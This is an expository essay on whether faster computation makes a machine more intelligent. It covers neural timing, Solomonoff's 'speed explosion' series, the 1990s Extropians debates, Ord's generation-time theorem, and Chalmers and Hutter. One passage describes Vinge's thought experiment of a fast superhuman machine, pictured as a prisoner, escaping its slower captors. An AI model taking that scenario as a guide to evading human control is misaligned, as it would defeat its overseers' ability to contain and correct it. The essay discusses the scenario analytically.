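# Speed and Intelligence: Whether a Machine That Thinks Faster Is Thereby More Intelligent

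## What it means for a machine to be faster than a brain

Brains and computers both work by passing signals among very large numbers of small parts, but the computer's parts are much faster. A nerve cell can send at most a few hundred pulses a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks several billion times a second. Writers on the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve machines too quickly for people to follow, have concluded from this gap that computers will outthink people and that inventions people expect in the distant future will arrive soon after.

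Whether a machine that runs faster than a brain is more intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" covers. Two chess players who always choose the same moves, one after a minute's thought and the other after an hour's, would seem equally good to anyone reading the record of their games. But if they played with a clock, the slower one would repeatedly lose on time. The answer also depends on whether faster parts make thinking faster.

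The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a workable definition of intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They examined more than seventy earlier definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and kept what most of them shared. They grant that nobody can show one definition to be the correct one, but theirs gives sensible results in easy cases. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but rates very low, because it can do almost nothing else. The definition doesn't mention time. Legg and Hutter knew of rival definitions that do, including one that makes intelligence the best use of limited resources, time among them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they called such additions "either superfluous, or wrong",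 though not everyone agrees.

### Neurons and transistors

A neuron is a cell with branching inputs, a body and one long output fibre, the axon. At rest, its inside is about 70 thousandths of a volt below its outside, because the cell keeps pumping charged atoms across its membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). This pulse hardly varies in size, so a stronger input produces more pulses rather than bigger ones. After each pulse the cell needs another millisecond or two to recover, so most neurons cannot fire more than a few hundred times a second, and many fire much less often.

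The pulse travels because the voltage swing in one patch of axon opens the channels in the next. On a bare axon it moves at about half a metre to ten metres a second. Many axons have a fatty wrapping with gaps in it. In these axons the pulse regenerates only at the gaps and can exceed 100 metres a second. At the far end it usually triggers the release of a chemical, which drifts across a narrow cleft to the next cell. This step adds roughly a millisecond.

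A transistor is a switch without moving parts. A voltage at one terminal lets current flow between the other two, or stops it. Engineers wire transistors into small circuits that perform simple operations, such as turning on only when both inputs are on, and chain these circuits together to add or compare numbers. One transistor can switch in a few trillionths of a second. A chain of them takes longer to settle, so the chip has a clock, a regular electrical signal whose cycles fix when each stage takes in the settled result of the stage before. At a clock rate of three gigahertz, or three billion cycles a second, each cycle lasts a third of a billionth of a second, in which light travels ten centimetres. Electrical signals in wires travel at between half and nearly the full speed of light.

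A processor clock that ticks three billion times a second runs ten million times as fast as a neuron that fires three hundred times a second. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom based part of his case for machine superintelligence on a ratio of this size.

### Serial speed and throughput

A baker takes four hours to mix dough, let it rise and bake a loaf. With nine more ovens and some hired help, the shop can make ten loaves in those four hours, but a customer who orders one at eight in the morning still waits until noon. Loaves per day measure the shop's throughput, which is the total work it does in a given time, including work done side by side. The customer's wait depends on the shop's serial speed, which is how fast it completes steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. Faster yeast would shorten the wait because the dough would rise sooner.

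Computing jobs also differ in how easily they can be split up. Brightening a photograph splits into millions of separate jobs, since no pixel depends on any other. A long proof is hard to split because each line uses the lines above it.

The brain has low serial speed and enormous throughput. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman, in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), put it at roughly a hundred billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, though later counts are nearer 86 billion neurons. On Feldman's figures, a single pulse from every neuron delivers a million billion signals. He contrasted this with the conventional computer, where nearly all the hardware is memory that sits idle until the processor accesses it. Neural signals depend on charged atoms crossing a membrane, which limits their speed. No animal grows copper wire, but a growing brain can add cells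 and connections that all work at once.

The brain can make up for slow neurons by using many at once, but only where the work can be divided among a practical number of them. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres. If the brain kept one neuron for every line that could join two points in the eye's image, it would need a million times a million neurons by Feldman's estimate, ten times as many as it has.

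### How long a step of thought takes

A single pulse is only a tiny part of thinking, so cognitive scientists time thought with a larger unit, the cognitive cycle. This is the shortest round of taking in information, processing it and choosing the next mental or physical act. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) gives the most detailed estimate of its length in people. It uses LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised regions at once.

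A person who must press a button when a light turns green takes 80 to 100 milliseconds to recognise the light. Madl and colleagues base this figure on two kinds of evidence. Recordings from inside the brains of epilepsy patients could be used to identify the category of an object within 100 milliseconds of the patient seeing it, and magnetic pulses to the visual areas disrupted vision most between 80 and 100 milliseconds and hardly at all afterwards. The person becomes conscious of the light 200 to 280 milliseconds after it appears, an estimate based largely on comparisons between words people noticed and words that a second image hid from them. Choosing what to do then takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds. The whole process, from the light's appearance to the choice, takes 260 to 390 milliseconds, or about three rounds a second.

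Their figures are working estimates. The experiments used very simple pictures and sounds and mostly required no recall, and tasks that draw on memory can take much longer. Other models of the mind give shorter rounds. ACT-R and EPIC treat thinking as the firing of if-then rules. The Model Human Processor, devised by Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell, predicts how long people need for practical tasks. Madl and colleagues give the figures below, in milliseconds, for each model.

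| Model | Recognising the stimulus | From stimulus to chosen act | Making the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA | 80–100 | 260–390 | about 20 |
| ACT-R | 85 | 185 | 50 |
| EPIC | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Model Human Processor | 100 (range 50–200) | 170 (range 75–370) | 70 (range 30–100) |

The models' estimates differ by a factor of about two, which matters little compared with a ratio of ten million. In all of them, the smallest complete act of thought takes at least a large part of a quarter of a second, dozens of times longer than a pulse. Fuller kinds of thinking take longer still. In a 1990 book, Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, sorted human activity into bands by duration. Ludwig summarises the bands as biological (up to 10 milliseconds), cognitive (a tenth of a second to ten seconds), rational (minutes and hours) and social (days and months), with recognisably cognitive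 behaviour appearing only at about one second.

Like the bakery, the cycle has two speeds, how long one round takes and how many rounds are completed each second. *Embodied Intelligence*, a later paper on LIDA, explains that rounds can overlap, because one can still be choosing an act while the next is already taking in the scene. *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, on the website Reducing Suffering, quotes a description of the model in which this overlap allows five to ten rounds a second, though each lasts 300 milliseconds or more. The top of that range looks too high, because Madl and colleagues tie each new conscious content to a brain rhythm of four to seven beats a second, and only one content can be conscious at a time. The length of a step also depends a good deal on how researchers define it. *Frequency matters*, a review of rhythms in the hippocampus, reports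 that researchers who asked how close together two flashes must be to look simultaneous arrived at a "moment" of about 55 milliseconds.

A brain's speed can also be measured by its output. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology reviewed a century of experiments and found that people process at most around 10 bits of information a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a good video stream carries about 8 million of them a second. At three cognitive cycles a second, 10 bits comes to about three per cycle, roughly a choice among ten options. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling because the underlying neurons could handle far more. The capacity of a mind's parts is therefore not a reliable guide to its speed.

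### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 Feldman and his colleague Dana Ballard turned the slowness of neurons into an argument about how brains must work. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in *Spikes and Computation in Sensory Processing*, gives the usual figures. Successive pulses from a neuron come about 5 milliseconds apart, and a person can make a high-level decision, such as recognising a face, in about half a second. If each stage of the work must wait for a pulse from the stage before, then

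500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps.

The brain recognises a face in no more than about a hundred sequential steps. Billions of neurons across the brain can act together in each step, but the sequence cannot get longer.

The argument was aimed at the artificial intelligence programs of the day, which carried out stored instructions one after another and needed many thousands of them for even modest tasks. Feldman later wrote that such a program would be too slow "by many orders of magnitude" on neural hardware. In a one-page note, *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), he had already argued more broadly that the "remarkably small number" of sequential steps in intelligent activity gave reason to doubt any theory of mind built on central control and the manipulation of symbols. Researchers who accepted this turned to networks of many simple units working at the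 same time, the forerunners of today's neural networks.

Later measurements lowered the limit. Brain signals for pictures with and without animals begin to differ within 150 milliseconds, and people can begin to move their eyes towards a face within 100, according to slides by Thorpe (2019). He estimated that there are about ten layers of neurons between the eye and the cells that respond to faces, at 10 milliseconds a layer, which leaves each neuron time to fire at most once. That allows about ten steps, compared with Feldman's hundred. But these reactions are over before the sight becomes conscious, which Madl and colleagues estimate happens at 200 milliseconds, and they are better evidence about seeing than about thinking. The hundred-step limit applies to what people do in one glance, while an hour of deliberation has room for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds.

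A teaching page from the University of Hong Kong points out that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Clicking "print" is one step for the user but many for the machine, which must print the letters one by one. Likewise, a neuron may weigh thousands of inputs before it fires once, and a processor handling those inputs one at a time would need thousands of operations to do the same. The figure of a hundred steps is therefore imprecise, but the main point still holds, because only a hundred successive events 5 milliseconds apart fit into half a second, however much happens in each.

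### A tick is not a step

The objection is more damaging to the ratio of ten million, because a tick of a processor's clock and a step of thought are different units, and dividing one rate by the other gives a number without a clear meaning. The time a machine needs for a thought is the number of steps it must take in sequence multiplied by the time each step takes, and the clock rate affects only the time per step.

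A fast clock does not guarantee fast thought, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose a single processor simulates a brain of a hundred billion neurons, with ten thousand connections each, by handling one connection per tick at three billion ticks a second. It would need almost four days to simulate a single 5-millisecond step, and more than a year to recognise a face that a person recognises in half a second. A practical machine would be faster, because real chips perform many operations per tick, engineers use thousands of chips together, and most neurons are silent at any given moment. But the hardware has to match the brain's throughput before a faster clock can produce faster thought. SpiNNaker, a machine that Steve Furber's group at Manchester designed to simulate networks of neurons, has 18 processor cores on a chip and 48 chips on a board. According to Thorpe's slides, the goal was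 to simulate a billion neurons, about one per cent of a brain, in real time.

For some tasks, a processor needs far fewer steps than a person. It multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a handful of clock ticks because it has circuits for the job, while a person with pencil and paper needs minutes and hundreds of cognitive cycles. Each kind of machine has its own steps, which need not match the brain's. A language model's step is to produce one token, a fragment of text, which takes millions of ticks.

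Madl and colleagues built a small program that shows how loosely the two units can be related. It takes the role of the person with the button, and over thirty trials it reacted in 283 milliseconds on average, against about 200 for people. The agreement is weak evidence for their model, because they had set the program's internal timings to match human data. The program looks for something to attend to every 200 simulated milliseconds and picks an act every 110, although the computer needs very little time to do the picking. With shorter settings it would press the button sooner on the same chip at the same clock rate, but it could still only press the button or leave it alone.

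## 1958 to 1998: the idea of speed that feeds on itself

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first computers that stored their own programs, compared neurons with electronic parts in *The Computer and the Brain*, a set of unfinished lectures published in 1958, the year after his death. He estimated that the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as fast as neurons, but he did not argue that this speed would make the computer the better thinker. Neurons were much smaller and used much less energy, and he estimated that a given volume of neurons performed about ten thousand times as many operations a second as the same volume of electronic parts. He took these differences as a reason for the two to work differently, the brain with many slow parts at once and the computer with fewer, faster parts acting mostly in sequence.

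Von Neumann also talked about technology speeding up. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s about progress approaching a "singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes this recollection but thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds.

The British statistician I. J. Good added superhuman minds to the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in machine intelligence as machines designed better machines.

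Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, and it doesn't specify how fast they do it. Its premises would hold even if each machine took a century to design its successor, though few people would call the result an explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but that estimate covers only when the process would start.

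### How the doublings add up to four years

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, supplied the missing clock in 1985. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the simplest form of his idea. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, a version of the trend known as Moore's Law, because engineers keep finding ways to make faster chips. Now suppose that programs running on those chips take over the engineers' work. Their first doubling takes two years, as it did for people. They then run on machines that are twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

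2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Halving every term of the series gives the same series without its first term, so half the total equals the total minus 2, and the total is 4. An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into four years. This is a speed explosion, a runaway rise in computing speed that doesn't require machines to think any better.

It does need a good deal else:

- At the start, the programs do all the research, and do it as well as people did.
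- Every doubling takes the same two years of thinking, however many doublings came before it.
- Those two years consist entirely of thinking, so nobody waits for a factory, a delivery or a test.
- The programs move to the faster chips as soon as they have designed them, at no cost.
- A chip that is twice as fast makes the programs think twice as fast.
- There is no fastest possible computer.

The arithmetic depends most on the second assumption. If each doubling takes 50% more thinking than the one before, the times shrink by only a quarter at each step (2 years, 1½ years, 13½ months) and add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much thinking as the one before, every doubling lasts two years, and the machines do no better than the engineers they replaced. So the runaway happens only if the thinking needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the machines' speed.

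The series is simpler than the model Solomonoff published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which dealt with the price of computing and the number of researchers. He assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing halved every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community would have doubled, and he expected the halving time to drop to two years.

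He wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

The first equation makes the community grow by whatever the year's money buys. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the size of the community, with A set at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 halves the cost in four years. Combining them gives

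dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because c appears squared, the community grows at an increasing rate and becomes infinite in a finite time for any spending above zero. Solomonoff measured annual spending as a fraction of the cost, at starting prices, of an artificial community as large as the human one. If spending equals that full cost each year, the community becomes infinite in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

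To get dates from the equation, he had to estimate prices. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines, costing 100 billion dollars in total, would match the world's computer scientists. After forty years of falling costs, the same hardware would cost 100 million dollars. If ten million dollars a year were spent from then on, the equation would reach infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s.

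Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high", but that hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely, enough to produce a century's worth of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in a single year. He thought infinities in an equation usually showed where it stopped being valid, and that this one would probably fail in assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because a new technology had arrived each time, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see a few more on the way, but for those beyond them he admitted to having only faith, based on past performance.

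Solomonoff's model adds more machines without making each one think faster, and assumes that the work will be finished sooner. In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that a machine with several times a scientist's capacity would do far more than several times the science, because human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one machine could share everything. Economists usually assume the opposite. Ord describes their "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done because they duplicate each other's work and need more coordination. The four-year series avoids this problem because it speeds up the same researchers instead of adding more.

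Speeds do not even have to keep doubling. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out, in papers of 1999 and 2003 that Ord summarises, how much faster each generation of machines must be. Suppose the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and the hundredth a hundred times. The rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their sum has no limit. The third and fourth rounds together last more than a year, and so do the next four, and the next eight. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number (4 times, 9 times, 16 times), the rounds add up to about 3.3 years and the infinity comes back. Moravec found that the boundary lies only slightly above the first case. The nth generation must be faster than the first by a factor greater than

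n × log n × log log n × …

Below that boundary there is no singularity, but growth can still be startling. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, a hundred rounds take about ten years and a million rounds take about 29. By then each round of designing and building a computer lasts only one minute.

### Vinge's prisoner and his dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected abrupt change largely because of speed. He thought people could solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test solutions in their heads, without waiting for animals to live or die. In his view, machines that ran such simulations much faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived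 before 2005 or after 2030, and that developments people thought were a million years away would probably happen within the next century.

Yet Vinge also drew the clearest distinction of his time between a faster mind and a better one, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would find a way out. Ten years for the prisoner would last about five minutes for the captors. Vinge called such a mind, human in kind but very fast, "weak superhumanity".

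The example works best if the prisoner can plan its escape alone. If it has to talk a guard into opening the door, a ten-second answer from the guard would take nearly four months of the prisoner's time. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at his ratio is tens of thousands of years of experience. He also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, those years would pass in a day or two of outside time.

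"Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely, so he offered a comparison: "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed." He asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. At the prisoner's speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain experience but no human insight. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used a fast-thinking dog to argue against the whole idea of a singularity, but Vinge meant his example as advice to forecasters. He thought that many of them were picturing weak superhumanity, and that the strong kind would matter more.

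The dog example shows that thinking faster does not help a mind with a task it could not do in any length of time. It is weaker evidence about sped-up people, because people can do a great deal with an extra thousand years, such as learn mathematics, write down what they find and build on it. Vinge accepted this in a September 1998 post about uploads, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Uploads are human minds copied into computers and run at a higher clock rate. Vinge wrote that such minds would not become much greater within themselves and that, even if immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint. But they would still look superhuman to everybody outside, he wrote.

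### The dispute on the Extropians list

The four-year series reached a wider audience through the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, posted a short version of it. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, but once computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Computer power would then become infinite four years after the artificial researchers matched human ones. He wrote that no extra smartness was necessary because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law."

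The economist Robin Hanson answered him in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that "Computer power does not equal smartness," and asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years.

Later the same day, William Kitchen (1996) addressed both points in the same thread. He thought the first did not apply, because the scenario begins with machines roughly as intelligent as people, and from then on advances in speed alone would be enough, even if the machines never became any smarter. He is right, given that starting point. Human engineers have doubled computing speed many times, so machines that think as well as those engineers have the ability the task requires, unlike Vinge's dog. Hanson's remark would count against a claim that speed produces human-level thinking in the first place, but the four-year series starts from that level.

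Kitchen then raised a stronger objection to the series than Hanson had. Chip designers used programs to lay out circuits, check them for errors and simulate them, and each generation of chips made those programs better. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The case for "two subjective years" assumes instead that the designers stayed the same while their chips improved, so that a doubling must take a fixed amount of human thought. Because the effort had grown while the doubling time held steady at two years, each doubling had taken more work than the last. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to produce a similar curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant time between doublings. He could not rule out a singularity, but saw no adequate reason to assume one.

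Eugene Leitl (1996) disputed the series on hardware grounds the next day, denying that computer power was still doubling smoothly every two years. He argued that processors were getting faster but could fetch data from memory hardly any faster, and that bloated software used up the gains. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready to program, while his newer one needed a string of commands before he could begin. His complaint concerns the fifth assumption in the list above, since a faster chip speeds up a researcher only if the rest of the machine keeps pace.

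In 1998 Hanson tried to organise a more careful debate. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

Hanson began by interpreting Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors involved get faster. He thought history counted against this in two ways. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although the processors involved, human brains, had not become faster. And over the past century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it.

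The programmer Hal Finney replied that other causes could explain the earlier acceleration, and that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. He thought the effect might be large if computers' total power overtook that of human brains and then grew to thousands or millions of times as much, with methods of solving problems as good as people's. Hanson found this a plausible way to think about growth, but noted that it led only to a doubling every two years or so, which might not be fast enough for the scenario Vinge described. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from June of that year, Hanson (1998) had traced growth to the supply of and demand for investment capital, without giving processor speed a central place. He inferred from past trends that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about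 a century and a half.

On 18 September Hanson returned to the four-year series, which Yudkowsky had by then expanded in an essay, "Staring Into the Singularity". Hanson called it the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, and asked what was supposed to drive the doublings. If it was the thinking of the whole human race, the doubling time should have fallen in step with the tripling of the population since 1930, and it had not. If it was the thinking of hardware researchers alone, hiring more of them should shorten the doubling time in proportion. He did not believe that it had, or that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the time.

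These examples all concern numbers of people. They are strong evidence against Solomonoff's published model, in which a community twice the size makes progress twice as fast, but weaker evidence against the four-year series, which keeps the number of researchers fixed and raises their serial speed. Kitchen had pointed out two years earlier that each doubling takes more effort than the last. This counts against both versions, because fast researchers would have to do the extra work too.

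Damien Sullivan, another participant, made a similar point about chip design. By 1998 engineers were already using each generation of chips to design a faster one, and this feedback had not caused an explosion. He divided thinking into coming up with ideas, testing them and remembering them. Paper had long ago taken over much of the remembering, and computers were taking over the testing, at superhuman speed. He saw machines that also came up with ideas as the obvious next step, but saw no reason why this step should turn steady exponential growth into an explosion.

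Yudkowsky gave up the series as a forecast the same day. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant it as an illustration of feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it." He did not consider it plausible as an actual scenario, since nothing justified assuming an endless run of doublings, or that AI researchers would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human ones. He also said that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence as opposed to "mere speed", all of which he expected to make things go faster. He still concluded from it that once machines can affect how fast machines improve, nobody can assume that progress will keep to the pace that human researchers set. He expected a singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with transhuman abilities in science and technology.

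This was a considerable retreat from 1996, when recursive Moore's Law was supposed to be enough on its own. The argument that remained was a reason to doubt forecasts based on the human pace, with no figure for the new pace. Vinge had already declined to defend a figure. Asked for his core claims, he offered two, that superhuman intelligence looked feasible if technical progress went on for another few years and that it would bring kinds of progress people would find harder to understand. Hanson, who had been trying to examine a theory about how fast things would go, conceded defeat of a sort ("O.K. Uncle"). He concluded that Vinge had strong opinions about speed but did not count them as part of his concept.

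### When every round takes time

The participants of 1998 had no agreed way to tell a runaway from growth that is merely very fast. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, provided one in August 2026. The earlier models, and several recent ones by economists, mostly use equations in which improvement is continuous and each gain immediately starts to produce further gains. Real improvements come in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

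Ord therefore keeps track of the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes in which an AI system helps to build its successor. He borrows the term from the study of populations and epidemics. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount by which that round raises some measure of the machines' ability. His theorem states that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

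T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If only finitely many rounds fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, the total gain by that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds fit in but their gains add up to a finite amount, the total never passes that amount. If infinitely many rounds fit in and their gains add up without limit, ability passes every level before that date.

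A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to take a finite total time and their gains to add up without limit. Ord gives two examples to show that easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value. Ability soon becomes too large to write in ordinary notation, but there is no singularity because the times add up without limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ of a unit of time and adds only 1/n to ability. This produces a singularity because the total time is finite and the gains, though tiny, add up without limit.

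The four-year series passes the test because its rounds add up to four years and its doublings have no limit. Good's 1965 argument covers only the gains and contains no reason for the rounds to get shorter. Solomonoff's published equation reaches infinity because every fall in price immediately adds researchers. Ord shows that growth driven by a squared term, as Solomonoff's is, has no singularity if improvements arrive at fixed intervals, though it is still faster than exponential.

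A lower limit on the generation time stops the series from reaching infinity. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, but the fifth takes another 3 months instead of six and a half weeks. It ends exactly four years after the start, when the original series would have reached infinity. The machines are then 32 times as fast as they were at the start.

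| Doublings completed | Speed, compared with the start | Time taken with no floor | Time taken with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 3 years 10½ months | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4 years less 34 hours | 5 years 3 months |
| 20 | about a million times | 4 years less 2 minutes | 7 years 9 months |

The floor greatly changes the mathematics but would matter less to people living through the speedup. Machines that become 16 times as fast every year would still pass a million times their starting speed within eight years. That result depends on the other assumptions, especially that each doubling takes no more thinking than the last.

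Ord thinks it very likely that a round of improvement has some minimum length. AI could improve AI through loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks, in seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. The longer loops could become much shorter, but each probably includes some work that takes a minimum amount of time however fast the researchers think. For example, a factory needs a minimum amount of time to produce a new generation of chips, especially one that requires a new manufacturing method. These are engineering judgements, not part of the theorem, and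 Ord does not say how long the shortest possible round would be. But the series can reach infinity only if rounds shrink to a second, then a microsecond, then less, so a minimum of almost any length would prevent it.

Ord also sketches what might happen instead. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace human researchers set. As machines take over the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and later levels off as the machines approach some ceiling on ability. If so, the mathematics of a runaway could describe the middle period well and still be wrong about the end. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the technological singularity, had also doubted the mathematical one, because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come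 "from a finite world". Ord is not reassured that growth is unlikely to become infinite. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years of progress.

Thirty years after Hanson's two-sentence reply, Ord's paper takes up the point of its first sentence as a problem of measurement. Many recent models avoid having to measure intelligence by tracking how efficiently machines compute, and Ord says they describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Efficiency could rise without limit while some abilities did not improve. Much recent progress has come from training AI models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would extend today's methods to work that nobody can reliably score.

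## From 2010: whether speed is part of intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines that think better and better, from a speed explosion, in which machines compute faster and faster. He pointed out that neither implies the other. If each machine in a line took two years to design a more intelligent successor, intelligence could rise without limit while speed stayed the same. The four-year series is a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, because its artificial engineers get faster without limit but think in the same way as before.

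Chalmers assumed that such engineers would not become more intelligent, because he did not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. He did not argue for this, and his main argument hardly depends on it. That argument goes from AI at least as intelligent as an average person, to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The last step relies on Good's reasoning, and speed affects only how soon it happens. Chalmers allowed decades for it, and noted that machines on hardware much faster than brains would probably need less time.

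### How the two explosions combine

Chalmers thought the two explosions would work particularly well together. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. As in the four-year series, infinitely many generations fit into four years, but now intelligence also passes every finite level.

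The 10% improvement in each generation accounts for the whole gain in intelligence, and the doubling of speed only shortens the time it takes. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible mark of superintelligence. At 10% a generation, reaching it takes 49 generations, or 98 years if each takes two years. If speed doubles with each generation, all 49 fit into the four years. After ten generations, with less than two days of the four years left, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

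That 10% is also the more doubtful assumption. It requires that more intelligent machines be proportionately better at designing machines, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis and treats as the crucial premise of his argument. He considers that it might fail, with a 10% gain leading to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Continued forever, those gains would total about 21%. If speed kept doubling regardless, the machines would become infinitely fast within four years but would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than when they started. Whether they were superintelligent would then depend entirely on whether speed is part of intelligence.

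Copying human brains into computers raises the same difficulty. Chalmers doubts that this method alone can produce anything above human intelligence, because beyond a certain point, improving the copy only makes it closer to the original brain. He still thinks copying could make above-human intelligence arrive earlier, since copied researchers on fast hardware might find another method much sooner than biological researchers would. Vinge had called such sped-up minds weakly superhuman, but on Chalmers's assumption they would be no more intelligent than the people they were copied from.

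### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) asked what it would mean for intelligence to explode, a question Chalmers had set aside. He imagined a society of software minds living in a simulated world. People outside watch as the computers running this world become more powerful. What the inhabitants and the onlookers notice depends on what the extra power speeds up.

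If the whole simulation speeds up, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks, rivers and neighbours speed up by the same factor as their thoughts. They could detect the change only by looking outside, where people would appear to slow down but, as Hutter remarks, not to become any dumber. If the speed rose as it does in the four-year series, an endless future inside would fit into four years outside, and the inhabitants would see the outer world slow almost to a stop.

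The onlookers could record events and replay them slowly, but not for long. At a thousand times normal speed, a day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch at a pace a person can follow. Eventually the recording equipment could not keep up either, and they could measure only rough statistical properties. Hutter suspects the activity would come to look like noise, because a society with a use for every bit of memory would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks random. So the computers' speed might explode without anyone inside or outside experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

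The result is different if only the mind speeds up. An investor who receives one market report a day would, if she thought a thousand times faster, experience nearly three years in which to study each one. Her decisions should improve, and Hutter counts this kind of reflection as a key part of intelligence. But there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from one report, and she could easily reach it in the first few weeks.

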